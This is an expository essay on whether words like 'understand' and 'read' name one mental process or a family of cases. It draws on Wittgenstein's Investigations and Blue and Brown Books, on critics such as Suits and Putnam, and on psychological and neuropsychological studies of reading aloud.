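# Whether "understanding" and "intention" name one mental process or a family of cases

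## The question, and what a family-resemblance concept is

Everyday words for describing minds, such as "understand", "intend" and "read", each cover a wide range of cases. Someone who understands a joke sees at once what is funny in it, and usually laughs. Understanding a proof can take a week of work, after which the reader can say why each line follows from the lines before. A soldier who understands an order may simply carry it out, without any thought he could report afterwards. A woman who understands her friend knows what will hurt him and when to leave him alone, though she may be unable to state any rule for it. Philosophers disagree about why the same word applies to all four cases.

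One answer, the single-process view, is that the word "understanding" names a single process or state, and the laughing, explaining and obeying are outward signs of it. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), the Austrian-British philosopher, argued in his later work that there need be no such process or state. The cases may instead be linked by overlapping similarities, as the members of a family look alike without all having the same nose. Philosophers now use the term "family-resemblance concept" for a concept whose instances have overlapping features, though no single feature has to be present in all of them.

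Whether the words name one process or a family of cases affects what a definition can achieve. If there is one process, investigators can hope to find it and so settle whether a doubtful case, such as a student reciting a proof by heart, is a true case of understanding. If there is only a family, a definition may still be useful, but it settles the doubtful case by adding a boundary that the ordinary word doesn't have.

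### Games

Wittgenstein introduced the idea in sections 65 to 71 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. Before these sections, he describes "language-games", small exchanges such as a builder calling for slabs and an assistant bringing them. In section 65, an imagined critic complains that he has never said what all these activities have in common that makes them language. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that they have no such common feature. He says we call them all "language" because they are related to one another in many different ways.

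Section 66 contains the example that made the idea famous. Wittgenstein lists board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games, and tells the reader to "look and see" whether they have something in common rather than argue that they must. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but nobody wins at ring-a-ring-a-roses, and a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it is not competing with anyone. Patience has only one player. Luck matters in some games and skill in others, and skill at chess is very unlike skill at tennis. Shawver points out in the commentary *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* that even the features that recur vary somewhat. For example, a tennis player can win the game and lose the set, or win the set and lose the match, but many other games that people win have no equivalent.

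In section 67 Wittgenstein calls these similarities "family resemblances" and compares extending the concept of number to spinning a thread. We twist fibre on fibre, and the thread is strong because many fibres overlap, though none runs its whole length. He then considers the objection that all the cases do have something in common, the disjunction of their features, since each has at least one of them. He calls this playing with words, like saying that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibres.

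The remaining sections deal with the worry that a word has no definite meaning if the things it names share no common feature. Wittgenstein replies that one can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but nobody needed one to use the word. Tennis has no rule about how high a player may throw the ball, yet it is still a game with rules. People could measure in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. Kuusela, in *Wittgenstein and the unity of good*, reads sections 70 and 71 as finishing this line of thought. On this reading, a speaker who cannot define "game" still knows what a game is, a blurred concept is still a concept, and one can explain it with examples that are not meant to hint at a common feature.

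In a short remark attached to these sections, Wittgenstein connects the topic to the mind. Someone asks me to teach the children a game, I teach them to gamble with dice, and he protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. The thought of excluding dice plainly need not have crossed his mind when he spoke. He is still right about what he meant, and no event at the time has to have made him right.

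### The craving for generality

Wittgenstein had worked out much of this twenty years earlier in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, which the Wittgenstein Project publishes online. There he focuses more on why people feel so sure that a common feature must exist. He traces this "craving for generality" to several sources. People treat a property as though it were an ingredient, so that beauty would be present in all beautiful things as alcohol is in beer and wine. They suppose that anyone who has learnt the word "leaf" must have a general picture of a leaf in mind, like the composite photographs Francis Galton made by superimposing many faces. Philosophers also take science as their model, and science succeeds by reducing many phenomena to a few laws.

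Another of his sources applies directly to words like "understand". He says people confuse two uses of the phrase "mental state". It can mean a state of consciousness, such as a toothache, or a state of a hypothetical mental mechanism. A person feels a toothache, whereas an investigator infers a mechanism to explain what people do. An argument that starts with one meaning and ends with the other proves nothing, and much of the dispute over understanding and intention depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

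The Blue Book also gives examples closer to the mind than games are. Someone expecting a visitor from four o'clock to half past might see the name in his diary, set out tea for two, wonder for a moment whether the guest smokes, and grow impatient towards half past. All this is expecting the visitor, but it could have gone differently in endless ways, and no one ingredient has to be there. Estimating a length by eye is similar. One man judges a building to be sixty feet high because it has four storeys of about fifteen feet each. Another imagines a tall man standing against the wall. A third can only say that the thing looks a yard long, and Wittgenstein suggests that he may have done nothing more than look and say so.

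These descriptions are persuasive, but they cover only what a person would notice or report. They are strong evidence against the claim that one conscious episode occurs in every case of expecting or estimating, but much weaker evidence against a mechanism that nobody notices.

### The idea stated exactly

*Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (Amanpour and Ghojogh, 2026) gives the smallest example of the structure. Item 1 has features a and b, item 2 has b and c, and item 3 has c and d. Items 1 and 3 share nothing, but all three form a chain because item 2 shares b with item 1 and c with item 3. Shawver illustrates the same structure with faces. Jack and Al have the same eyebrows, Al and Bob the same smile, and Bob and Elmer the same ears, but Jack and Elmer share none of the features she lists.

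A second pattern often goes by the same name. The philosopher Renford Bambrough imagined five objects and five features, A to E, with each object lacking a different feature: ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE and BCDE. No feature is common to all five objects, but any two share three features, and the group can be defined as the objects with at least four of the five. The chain has no such simple rule, and the objects at its ends share no features. Bambrough's pattern is thus much closer to an ordinary definition than the chain is, and anyone who calls "understanding" a family-resemblance concept should say which pattern it resembles.

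Wittgenstein's claim allows for features that all the cases share. All games are activities that take time, but so is eating lunch. These features therefore do not explain why we call something a game. Kuusela quotes a remark of 1932–33 in which Wittgenstein himself says that a feature common to every member of the family need not define the concept. Wittgenstein denies that there must be a feature which all the cases have and because of which we use the word.

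### The single-process view at its strongest

Feyerabend's (1955) review, *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, gives the best statement of the theory Wittgenstein was attacking. Feyerabend calls the theory T and reconstructs it in five points, warning that he took it from Wittgenstein's statements and that it might be an idealisation. According to T, every word stands for an object, which is its meaning, and these meanings are definite however people use the words. Everyday usage is unclear by comparison. The philosopher's task is therefore to discover the essence hidden beneath the usage and state it in a definition, which will explain why people use the word as they do. One checks the definition by experience, because the essence appears as a picture, a feeling or an inner process in the mind of whoever grasps it. Teaching a language means connecting words with these meanings.

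Applied to "understand", the theory has several attractions. It is a claim about an inner process, so the variety in what people do when they understand is no evidence against it. It also makes sense of deception and luck. A pupil who has memorised a proof may write exactly what a pupil who has understood it writes, and it is natural to say that something was going on in one of them and not in the other. In Feyerabend's account, the inner process enables a person to perform an activity correctly, so understanding would explain why someone gets the next case right, while a list of his performances would show only that he did. If the behaviour has nothing in common, a defender of T could propose a common brain process instead, then a conscious process, and then a subconscious one if introspection fails to find it.

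The fourth point, that the essence will show itself in experience, is the weak one. In the Blue Book, Wittgenstein argues that one candidate, a mental image, is not necessary for understanding. If I ask you to take a yellow ball out of a bag, you don't have to imagine something yellow before you can understand the order and look for a matching ball. Had I asked you to imagine a yellow patch instead, you could have done so without first imagining another one to understand me, so there is no reason to insist on an image for the ball either. Wittgenstein allows that such images may sometimes occur. His argument also does not rule out a process that no one experiences.

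### Three other views

Some defenders of unity don't appeal to experience at all. On their common-mechanism view, "understand" refers to whatever mechanism explains the typical cases, even if nobody knows what it is. The view treats the word like "gold". On a common account of such words, speakers were referring to the same substance for thousands of years before anyone knew that its atoms have 79 protons. Introspection is then irrelevant, and so is Wittgenstein's yellow ball. But if the typical cases of understanding turn out to depend on quite different mechanisms, as understanding a joke and understanding a proof well might, the word has no single thing to refer to. Only research could show whether this is so.

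On the cluster view, the word has no single referent, but its use is still orderly. Speakers apply it on several grounds, and which ground decides depends on the circumstances. Wittgenstein's example, in section 79 of the *Investigations*, is the name "Moses". A speaker may explain it as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, or as the child whom Pharaoh's daughter adopted, and if one description proves false he relies on another. Kuusela stresses that this is not family resemblance. The two descriptions support the same name, but being adopted by a princess does not resemble leading a people out of slavery. The grounds for saying that someone understands may well be of this kind, since laughing at the right moment and writing out the missing step of a proof are not much alike.

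"Understand" may also be more than one word. "Bank" has two meanings, the edge of a river and a place for money, and each has its own definition. On the several-concepts view, a mental word can also cover separate concepts, though they may be much closer in meaning than the two banks are. Wittgenstein thought "game" did not divide this way, because so many transitions lead from one sort of game to the next, but he allowed that some mental words do. He says in the Blue Book that expecting can consist in laying out teacups, and that there is a "totally different use" of the word for a particular sensation of tension. A rough test is to give one verb two objects. "She understood the order and the joke" sounds normal. "She understood the proof and her brother" sounds faintly like a witticism, which is some reason to suspect that understanding a person involves a second concept. But a sentence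 can also sound odd merely because its objects are far apart in the family.

The four views are easiest to tell apart by how their defenders would approach an unclear new case. Defenders of the single-process view would look for the process, and defenders of the common-mechanism view would look for the mechanism, regardless of what the person can report. Defenders of the cluster view would ask which grounds matter for the purpose at hand, and defenders of the several-concepts view would first ask which concept the speaker meant. Family resemblance is closest to the cluster view, but it concerns how the cases relate to one another, while the cluster view concerns the grounds on which people apply the word.

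### Criterion and symptom

In the Blue Book, Wittgenstein also distinguishes two kinds of grounds, criteria and symptoms. We learn to say that other people have toothache partly by seeing them hold their cheeks. Suppose someone then notices that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever people do this, and starts judging by the patch. If you ask him why the patch is evidence of toothache, he can answer that the two have always gone together. If you ask him the same about holding the cheek, he soon runs out of such answers, because this behaviour is part of what he learnt when he learnt the word. Holding the cheek is a criterion, which counts as grounds because of what the word means. The patch is a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany what the criterion establishes. A criterion can still mislead, since people sometimes fake toothache.

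The distinction between criteria and symptoms can shift. If medicine defines angina, in the old sense of a throat infection, by the presence of a certain bacillus, then the bacillus is the criterion and an inflamed throat is a symptom. Doctors could equally have defined the disease by the inflamed throat and discovered the bacillus later. Wittgenstein remarks that doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and that this need not be a deplorable lack of clarity.

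Suppose scientists find a brain process that accompanies understanding in every case they examine. They picked out those cases by the ordinary criteria, so Wittgenstein would call the process a symptom of understanding, however reliable it is. If they decide to make it the criterion, they change the meaning of the word, perhaps for good reasons. Common-mechanism theorists reply that the meaning hasn't changed, because the word always referred to the process and people have only found out what they were talking about. The case of gold shows that this reply is sometimes right, but whether mental words work like "gold" has to be decided word by word.

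### Could there be a common feature after all?

One critic of the games passage, the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, argued in a 1965 paper on family resemblance and the arts that Wittgenstein had looked for the wrong kind of feature. Members of a family do have descent in common, but it isn't visible in their faces because it is a relation between people, not a trait of any one of them, and two people can have the same nose without being related. Games might also share a relation, and Mandelbaum suggested a capacity to absorb players or spectators in something that serves no practical end.

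Part of Mandelbaum's objection fails. Wittgenstein's list in section 66 includes amusement and competition, which are relational rather than visible features, and he finds games without them. Mandelbaum's own candidate for a common feature also applies to novels and concerts, so even if all games have it, it is not what makes them games. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker defend the family metaphor by replying that the causes of family likeness are irrelevant, because the comparison is only meant to show that a common property need not exist. Their reply does not answer Mandelbaum's main point. A survey of how cases look cannot rule out a relation that isn't visible, and such relations are easy to think of for mental words. Every case of understanding might share an ability or a history of learning, for example, even if nothing observable reveals it.

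Bernard Suits went further and defined games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he argued that to play a game is to pursue a goal under rules that forbid the more efficient means of reaching it, and to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole, for example, would carry it there. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014) reports a similar proposal by John Searle, that in games people try to overcome obstacles that somebody created for that purpose. Searle claimed this only for paradigmatic games such as competitive sports, and he mentioned sides that obstruct each other. The card game patience has no such sides, but Suits's definition covers it.

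Suits's definition fits ring-a-ring-a-roses less well, because it is hard to say what the goal is or what the quicker way to reach it would be. A follower of Suits can answer that this is play and not a game. That may be fair to the English word, but Wittgenstein wrote *Spiel*, which covers both. The answer is also an example of how people tend to defend such definitions, by declaring that awkward cases fall outside them. Wittgenstein allowed this. He said that one may draw a boundary, and denied only that the boundary was there beforehand.

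Suits still showed that failure to find a common feature is weak evidence that none exists. Many readers had looked at games, seen no common feature and concluded that there was none, but his definition fits a surprisingly large number of them. How much this weakens Wittgenstein's position depends on what he was trying to establish. Hilary Putnam, whom Hauptli quotes, thought that the real targets were the large philosophical words, "language" and "reference", and that games were only a preliminary example. Kuusela argues that Wittgenstein only has to make it plausible that a working concept *could* lack a common feature, since that is enough to show that philosophers may not take one for granted. On this modest reading, even a perfect definition of "game" would remove an example but leave the argument intact. It also means that nobody can infer from the games passage that "understanding"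 is a family without looking at the cases of understanding.

### Where does a family stop?

The most troublesome objection is that everything resembles everything else in some respect. The earlier series of three items can continue with item 4, which has d and e, item 5, which has e and f, and so on to item 25, which has y and z. Each item shares a feature with the one before it, just as item 2 does with item 1. If sharing a feature with a member is enough for membership, item 25 is a member, and so is anything that shares a feature with item 25. Real cases need fewer steps. Chess and wars both have winning and losing, and wars and parades both have marching columns, so this rule would make a parade a game, though nobody calls it one.

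We can tighten the requirement, but the result then depends on how much we tighten it. If members must share two features instead of one, the original family of three splits into single items. Amanpour and Ghojogh met the same difficulty when they used family resemblance to write a program that sorts data into groups. The program scores how alike neighbouring points are, on a scale from 0 to 1, links those whose score reaches a threshold, and treats each connected chain as a family. They tried it on points along two intertwined spirals. It produced a great many groups at a threshold of 0.90, six at 0.70, and the two spirals at 0.60. They could call the last result correct because they already knew that there were two spirals. They also offer an automatic way to choose the threshold, which favours groups that are well separated and not too small, but they chose those preferences themselves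 rather than deriving them from the resemblances.

Readers of Wittgenstein have answered differently, partly because they disagree about what sections 65 to 67 mean. Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, distinguishes three readings. On the prevailing one, which he finds in Bambrough, Anthony Kenny, and Baker and Hacker, overlapping similarities justify our using one word. This reading is the most vulnerable to the objection, and its defenders say that only *relevant* similarities count. Al Zoubi replies that relevance does not exclude enough, because winning and losing are surely relevant to games but also occur in battles and competitions for jobs.

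J. Hunter and Bernd Prien prefer a historical reading, on which a word spreads over time from old cases to new ones that resemble them. Prien holds that similarity is necessary for each extension but not sufficient. So the concept's boundary lies where speakers happened to stop extending the word. Al Zoubi objects that this describes the boundary without explaining it, though he concedes in a note that for some concepts the boundary may simply be an accident of history. That concession seems reasonable, since English speakers might have extended "game" to duels, and there need be no deep reason why they did not.

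Al Zoubi, building on Heather Gert and Hans Sluga, reads Wittgenstein as holding that similarity is only one of several relations that can hold a concept together. Numbers, for instance, are more naturally connected by mathematical operations than by similarity. He points out that Wittgenstein often speaks of "relationships" and of a "family of cases" without mentioning resemblance, as in the discussion of reading in section 164. Al Zoubi also notes that Wittgenstein speaks only of similarities in his texts of the 1930s, including the Blue Book, so he may have changed his mind. The broader reading suits "understand" rather well, because understanding the words of an order is *part* of understanding the order, which is a connection between the two cases but hardly a similarity. However, Al Zoubi recognizes that this reading does not answer the objection that similarities are too plentiful,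 since relations in general are even more plentiful.

Something besides resemblance has to limit the family, and he describes two proposals without choosing between them. The first is that speakers' purposes limit it. Bambrough imagined islanders who sort trees into boat-building trees and house-building trees. The height and thickness of the trunks matter for what they build, so they see one kind where a botanist sees several. The second proposal is that human psychology makes some likenesses stand out. Both are plausible, and both weaken the claim that similarities by themselves explain our use of a word. The objection does not affect the negative half of Wittgenstein's claim, that no common feature is needed to explain that use.

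### What experiments on typicality show

The psychological proposal comes from Eleanor Rosch, who said she took literally Wittgenstein's instruction to look and see. In experiments she published with Carolyn Mervis in 1975, people listed the attributes of things that fall under one everyday noun, such as different pieces of furniture. The lists overlapped and criss-crossed much as Wittgenstein had described, and no single attribute defined a category. Rosch and Mervis then compared the lists with ratings of typicality, or how good an example of its category each item is. A chair, for example, is a more typical piece of furniture than a rug. Items rated as more typical generally shared more attributes with other members of their category.

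This is good evidence about how people sort things. It shows that a category can have a recognisable centre and be easy to use even if its users can't name an attribute that all its members share. This undermines the old argument that we could not use a general word unless we had grasped a common feature. Rosch concluded that categories follow from psychological principles rather than historical accident, which would help to explain why families do not spread without limit.

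It is much weaker evidence about what a word means. Most people find 3 a better example of an odd number than 2,847, although both fit the exact definition equally well. A typicality rating can reflect how familiar a thing is or how quickly it comes to mind, and neither determines whether it belongs to the category. Lists of attributes have a similar fault, because people leave out what is too obvious to mention, and a feature that every member has is likely to be obvious. People also can't list a common mechanism that is hidden from them. Asked to describe gold in 1700, they would have written "yellow" and "heavy". The same experiment on "understand" would very probably show the graded pattern, with following a proof near the centre and understanding a friend further from it, but a defender of any of the four views could accept that result.

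## Reading aloud

Wittgenstein studies "reading" more patiently than any other mental word, and he means something modest by it. In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated to two pupils in 1934–35, he uses the word for turning script into sounds, copying out a page of print, and writing from dictation. Sections 156 to 171 of the *Philosophical Investigations* rework the same material and add playing from a score. Reading in this sense does not include understanding the text, so a singer who has learnt Italian spelling but no Italian can read out an Italian libretto.

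Wittgenstein leaves understanding out of "reading" because understanding is what he is investigating. Vinten (2013), in *§156*, quotes Peter Hacker's remark that an example that already contained understanding could not help explain it. Vinten adds that the ordinary word often includes understanding, since someone who asks whether you can read German usually wants to know whether you understand it. The word also has other uses, and Affeldt (2026), in *As If I Could Read the Darkness*, finds the *Investigations* full of people reading gauges, clocks, faces and gestures. Compared with these, turning print into speech looks like one definite activity, so it is a favourable case for the single-process view. If the view failed there, that would count against it more than a failure with "understanding a friend".

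A person can read a word aloud without understanding it. The neuropsychologists Myrna Schwartz, Eleanor Saffran and Oscar Marin described a woman with dementia, WLP, who read "hyena" aloud correctly and then wondered what a hyena was.

### The newspaper reader and the beginner

Wittgenstein starts with an Englishman reading a newspaper. The man takes in some words as whole shapes, says others after seeing the first syllable or two, and occasionally reads letter by letter. He may say nothing, aloud or to himself, and we would still say he had read a sentence if he could repeat it afterwards more or less word for word. He may also read aloud correctly while thinking about something else, and be unable to say a moment later what the text was about.

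Wittgenstein concludes that we apply the word "reading" differently to a beginner and to a practised reader. A beginner spells his words out painfully, guesses some from the context and perhaps knows others by heart, and his teacher says that he isn't really reading the words he guesses or remembers. When he pretends to read an easy word, such as "the", the same thing may pass through his mind as through the mind of a practised reader who is reading it. The teacher counts only the second as reading, because she goes by what else each of them can do. Reading seems to be a special conscious activity, which only the reader knows he is doing, if we think mainly of the beginner.

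One could object that there must be some difference at the moment of speaking. Wittgenstein examines three possible differences: how the word feels, whether the speaker gets the sound from the letters by a rule, and what happens in the speaker's brain.

### A characteristic experience

There is quite a good case that reading involves a characteristic experience. Suppose A wants to convince B that he can read Cyrillic script. He learns a Russian sentence by heart and recites it while looking at the printed words. A certainly knows that he isn't reading, and he has none of the usual sensations of reading, such as hesitating over a word or looking at it more closely. Wittgenstein adds that losing one's place in a recitation feels different from misreading a word.

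In case 68, a fluent reader correctly reads out a text he has never seen, but the whole time he feels as if he is reciting something he knows by heart. Wittgenstein suggests in the *Investigations* that a drug might cause this. Hardly anyone would say that the man wasn't reading, and we would describe what he felt as a strange experience of reading.

In case 69, a man has the sensation of reading, but it is doubtful whether he is reading. He has been drugged and sees five marks that belong to no alphabet. He pronounces them as "above", with all the outward signs and feelings of reading. Some people would say he was reading, and others that it only seemed so to him. Someone then shows him the same marks in reverse order, and he reads E V O B A. In further tests he keeps giving each mark the same value. We are now much more inclined to say that he has made up an alphabet and is reading by it.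 The later tests changed our judgment without changing his original experience, so we can't have been judging by that experience.

The fluent reader is the stronger counterexample because we are sure that he is reading, which shows that the feeling isn't necessary. The drugged man is weaker evidence that the feeling isn't sufficient. Dreams support the same point, since people often have the feeling of reading in a dream when there is no text to read.

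Anyone can also try saying the numbers from one to twelve and then reading them off a clock face. It is surprisingly hard to say what one did the second time that made it reading. Wittgenstein remarks that there is a continuous series of cases between repeating a text from memory and spelling out every word with no help from memory or context. Most reading falls between the two.

Someone who thinks reading is a distinctive experience might make the subtler claim that the words come in a special way when we read. Wittgenstein asks him to read the letter A and report how the sound came, and there is little to report. Wittgenstein then looks at an unfamiliar squiggle and lets a sound occur to him. The sound is "U", and its coming did feel different from reading A, but he had told himself to wait for a sound, and he was a little tense and interested in the shape. Hauptli summarises the difference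 as lying in the situations and not just in us. If we used the squiggle every day for the sound "sh", that sound would soon come automatically.

Reading seems so distinctive partly because a page of print is itself distinctive. Its letters are much the same size, and the same few familiar words keep recurring. Wittgenstein thinks this uniformity accounts for much of the uniformity in the experience of reading. The experience becomes less uniform as soon as one reads a sentence in capitals or from right to left, or writes it out in Morse code.

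The last version of the idea is that we feel the letters causing our words. If you read a sentence, and then say a sentence while running your eye along a row of meaningless flourishes, your words seem connected with the marks only in the first case. Wittgenstein accepts that there is a difference, but denies that it is a perception of causing, since we generally find out about causes by experiment. A reader can say that the letters are his *reason* for saying what he says. The impression of being influenced comes mostly when we read slowly to observe it, and Wittgenstein warns us not to add that we have it unconsciously the rest of the time.

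In *Caveat Lector*, Robert Hanna (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from these sections, taking Wittgenstein to hold that reading always involves some causal influence of the letters on the reader, however much it varies otherwise. This interpretation is doubtful, because Wittgenstein discusses whether we *feel* such an influence in this passage and never says that it is always there. But the claim itself may well be true, and one can test it by changing the print and seeing whether the speech changes.

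### Deriving sounds from letters

Under the next definition, a person reads when he derives the copy from the original, which may be a printed text, someone's dictation or a score. This definition doesn't mention experience. Suppose we teach a man the sound of each Cyrillic letter, then give him a passage, and he pronounces it letter by letter as we taught him. Surely he derives the sounds from the letters, and surely this is reading.

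But all we know is that we taught the pupil the alphabet and that he then made the right sounds. Wittgenstein changes the task to make the deriving visible. In case 70 the pupil copies printed capitals into handwriting, using a table that lists the two side by side. We see him look up each letter, or hear him mutter a question about what a small *a* looks like, so he seems to be openly deriving the handwriting from the print.

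Wittgenstein then changes the copying gradually. An ordinary pupil copies BANANA as *banana*. In case 71 the pupil consults the table just as carefully but writes the letter one row further down each time, which gives *cbobob*. He has a rule, and we would probably still say that he was deriving his letters from the table. In case 72 he follows no simple pattern, but always writes *n* for A and *x* for B. If he also writes *q* for N, he gets *xnqnqn*. This could be deriving too, since he treats the same letter in the same way every time. In case 73 he writes *n* for the first A, *o* for the second and *p* for the third. If his Ns advance in the same way, BANANA becomes *xnqorp*. An observer could not tell this from six random letters, although the pupil followed a rule.

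Wittgenstein asks where the line falls between this last pupil and one who has no system. Fitting *some* rule can't be the test, because any finite string of letters fits a rule, if only one that lists them. We can't require the normal rule either, because that would exclude the pupil who wrote *cbobob*. Saying that the odd pupils understood the table differently doesn't settle the question. In the *Brown Book* Wittgenstein answers that such an understanding would be one more link between looking at the table and writing the letter, and that we could draw it as another table with its own pattern of arrows. The same question would then arise about the second table.

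Wittgenstein compares the search for the essence of deriving to looking for the real artichoke by pulling off its leaves. We took the careful looking-up in case 70 to be the outer covering of that essence, but when we removed it, nothing was left. Case 70 was a genuine case of deriving, but only one of a family of cases. Section 164 of the *Philosophical Investigations* applies the same conclusion to reading, and adds that we use different criteria for reading in different circumstances.

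The argument works against anyone who thinks deriving is something extra hidden behind the looking and writing. It works less well against a definition Wittgenstein does not consider in these sections, on which a person derives his words from the page if he would have said something different had the page been different. The man with the memorised Russian sentence fails this test, because he would go on reciting it if someone swapped the page for a railway timetable. A person reading the clock face passes if he would notice a 70 in place of the 7. The pupils in cases 71 and 72 also pass. Case 73 is harder, but even there what the pupil writes depends on the letter in front of him and the letters he has already copied.

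All the clear cases of reading aloud seem to involve dependence on the page, but this dependence comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary. Good readers often miss a misprint because they have partly guessed the word, so the print affected their reading of that word less than it seemed to.

### The first word

Wittgenstein uses a separate example, case 67 in the *Brown Book*, for the remaining definition, an inner mechanism. A trainer teaches people or animals to serve as reading machines, which make the right sounds when they see print. Early in his training, a pupil sees the word "table" and happens to say it. A bystander says the pupil is reading, but the trainer says it was an accident. The pupil then gets more and more words right, until the trainer says he can now read. Wittgenstein asks whether the pupil had read "table" after all and, if not, which word was the first he read.

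Wittgenstein says that the question of which word a pupil read first makes no sense unless someone gives it one. We could stipulate, for example, that it is the first word in his first run of a hundred correct words. The *Investigations* uses fifty. A pupil who gets 99 words in 100 right has about a 61 per cent chance of reading a given fifty words without a mistake, but only a 37 per cent chance with a hundred. So the two stipulations may well pick out different first words, and no fact about the pupil makes either one correct.

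When the trainer says that the pupil can read, he is describing a change in how the pupil generally reacts to print. A general change need not begin at any one word, so the trouble isn't that the trainer lacks information. The *Brown Book* compares the change to a row of dots that are close together at first and widely spaced later. The spacing plainly changes, but it is pointless to ask which dot is the last of the closely spaced ones.

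On other uses of "read", the question of which word or letter was read first has an answer. If reading is a particular feeling of passing from mark to sound, the pupil may be able to tell us at which word he first felt it. If the reader is a machine such as a pianola, an engineer can say that it began to read when somebody connected certain wires, and that the first letter it read was a *d*. The machine reads only once a certain part is connected, so "read" can simply mean that this part is working, whereas the trainer's use of the word is not tied to any such part.

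In section 158 someone objects that if we knew more about the brain, we could identify a first word read for the pupil too, because we could look inside and see the reading connection form. Wittgenstein asks how the objector knows the connection exists. If he has evidence, he should say how probable it makes the claim. If he thinks the connection simply *must* exist, he is telling us which kind of explanation he finds convincing.

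### Inner states as the best explanation

In the *Brown Book* Wittgenstein bluntly rejects our idea that different mechanisms in the real reader and the pretender determine who is reading: "no such mechanisms are known to us in these cases". The *Investigations* is a little more careful and calls them hypotheses, or models meant to explain and sum up what we observe.

*Wittgenstein on Reading* (1985), a Washington University dissertation, interprets Wittgenstein as trying only to undermine accounts of what reading *means* in terms of mental states, experiences or the brain. On this interpretation, brain science could still explain how people read. Critics in the 1960s doubted that one could separate meaning from explanation so sharply.

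Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued in *Operationalism and Ordinary Language* (1965) that the later Wittgenstein was essentially an operationalist, who held that the tests for applying a word fix its meaning. They called the resulting view of the mind logical behaviourism. On this view, the link between a mental word and the behaviour that justifies its use comes from the word's meaning. They objected that many good inferences rest neither on meaning nor on an observed correlation. For example, a physicist who sees a streak in a cloud chamber concludes that a charged particle went through, because that conclusion belongs to a theory that explains a great deal and predicts well. Nobody has observed particles alongside streaks and noticed a correlation, and the conclusion isn't a convention about the word "particle" either.

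Chihara and Fodor thought that we know about other minds in much the same way, and one of their examples was dreaming. In the 1950s, sleep researchers found that people woken during rapid eye movements usually reported a dream, and they began to use the eye movements to measure how long dreams last. It seems more natural to say that they had learned something about dreams than that they had replaced the old concept with a new one, which is what follows if a sleeper's waking report is the criterion of dreaming. On this approach, a teacher who hears a child read a page without mistakes infers an inner state that explains the performance and predicts how the child will read tomorrow's page. If the child was only guessing, the performance was misleading evidence for that state.

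Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, supports this with a comparison to disease names. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. One could reply that the word had changed its meaning, as Wittgenstein's treatment of such cases suggests. Putnam points out two awkward consequences of this reply. Doctors who said before the discovery that a virus caused polio would have been wrong, because "polio" as they used it covered cases without the virus. And a doctor who doubted that a patient with every textbook symptom had polio would have been contradicting himself. Putnam proposes instead that the name means the disease normally responsible for such and such symptoms. People can use a word like that for centuries without knowing the cause, and when they find it they don't have to change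 the meaning.

Putnam made the comparison for pain, but it also fits the teacher well. She can say without contradiction that a boy pronounced every word correctly and that she doubts he was reading. She suspects that he knows the page by heart, which would be an unusual cause of the usual symptoms.

She would settle the matter differently, though, by giving him a new page. The doctor has to look for a virus because more symptoms would not settle the question, whereas more reading normally does settle whether someone can read. Putnam also imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and never show it, to prove that pain is distinct from pain behaviour. There can be no parallel case for reading aloud, because a person who makes no sound isn't reading aloud, however well his brain is working. An *ability* to read could stay hidden in this way, but saying the right words is part of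 the activity of reading aloud.

### What two kinds of patient showed

The remark that no such mechanisms are known is out of date, whatever "reading" means. Much of the evidence comes from people who could read normally until brain damage took away part of the skill.

In 1973 the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described what they called surface dyslexia. Patients with this condition can still sound words out but make mistakes with irregular spellings, and may pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". One of their patients read "listen" as "Liston" and explained that this was the boxer, so he seems to have got the meaning from his own mispronunciation. Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington reported a very pure case, KT, in 1986. KT could read every invented word and all the common regular words in their test, but only 47 per cent of common irregular words and 26 per cent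 of rare ones. Most of KT's mistakes with irregular words followed the regular rules for turning spelling into sound.

Phonological dyslexia is close to the reverse. In 1983 Elaine Funnell described a patient, WB, who read more than 80 per cent of real words correctly but none of the 20 invented words in her test. Such patients can say words they know by sight but cannot read an invented word such as "dusp", which most schoolchildren can sound out.

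A store of familiar words doesn't contain invented words, and rules that relate letters to sounds give the wrong pronunciation for "pint". The two kinds of patient together suggest that a lesion can destroy the ability to read either invented or irregular words and largely spare the other ability. If so, the simplest explanation is that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

Max Coltheart and his colleagues built a computer model on this idea and presented it in full in *DRC* (2001). After identifying the letters, the model processes them by two routes at once. One route looks up the whole written word among nearly 8,000 one-syllable words and retrieves its pronunciation. The other converts the letters into sounds by rules, from left to right. The routes produce the same pronunciation for "mint" but different ones for "pint", so the model takes longer to pronounce "pint", as people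 do with rare irregular words. Damage to the word route causes errors like KT's, and damage to the rule route causes errors like WB's.

### One network or two routes

The rival approach began with the suspicion that reading aloud uses neither rules nor a list of words. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained an artificial neural network on 2,897 one-syllable words. After each attempt, the program slightly adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to bring the output closer to the correct pronunciation. By the end of training, the network produced the correct pronunciation for all but 77 of the words, including many irregular ones. It had no entry for "pint" and no rule for "i", since every word in its training affected the same set of connections.

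The network's weak point was invented words. Derek Besner and colleagues found in 1990 that it pronounced only about 50 to 60 per cent of them acceptably, while people manage about 90 per cent. This looked like the failure one would expect of a system without rules. But in 1996 David Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson published a network that represented letters and sounds better, which closed most of the gap. On invented words such as "taze", whose real neighbours all rhyme, it gave the regular pronunciation 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 93.8 per cent for people. On words such as "tave", which has both "gave" and "have" as neighbours, it scored 72.1 per cent and people scored 78.3. One mechanism can therefore handle both kinds of word, so being able to read both does not prove that there are two mechanisms.

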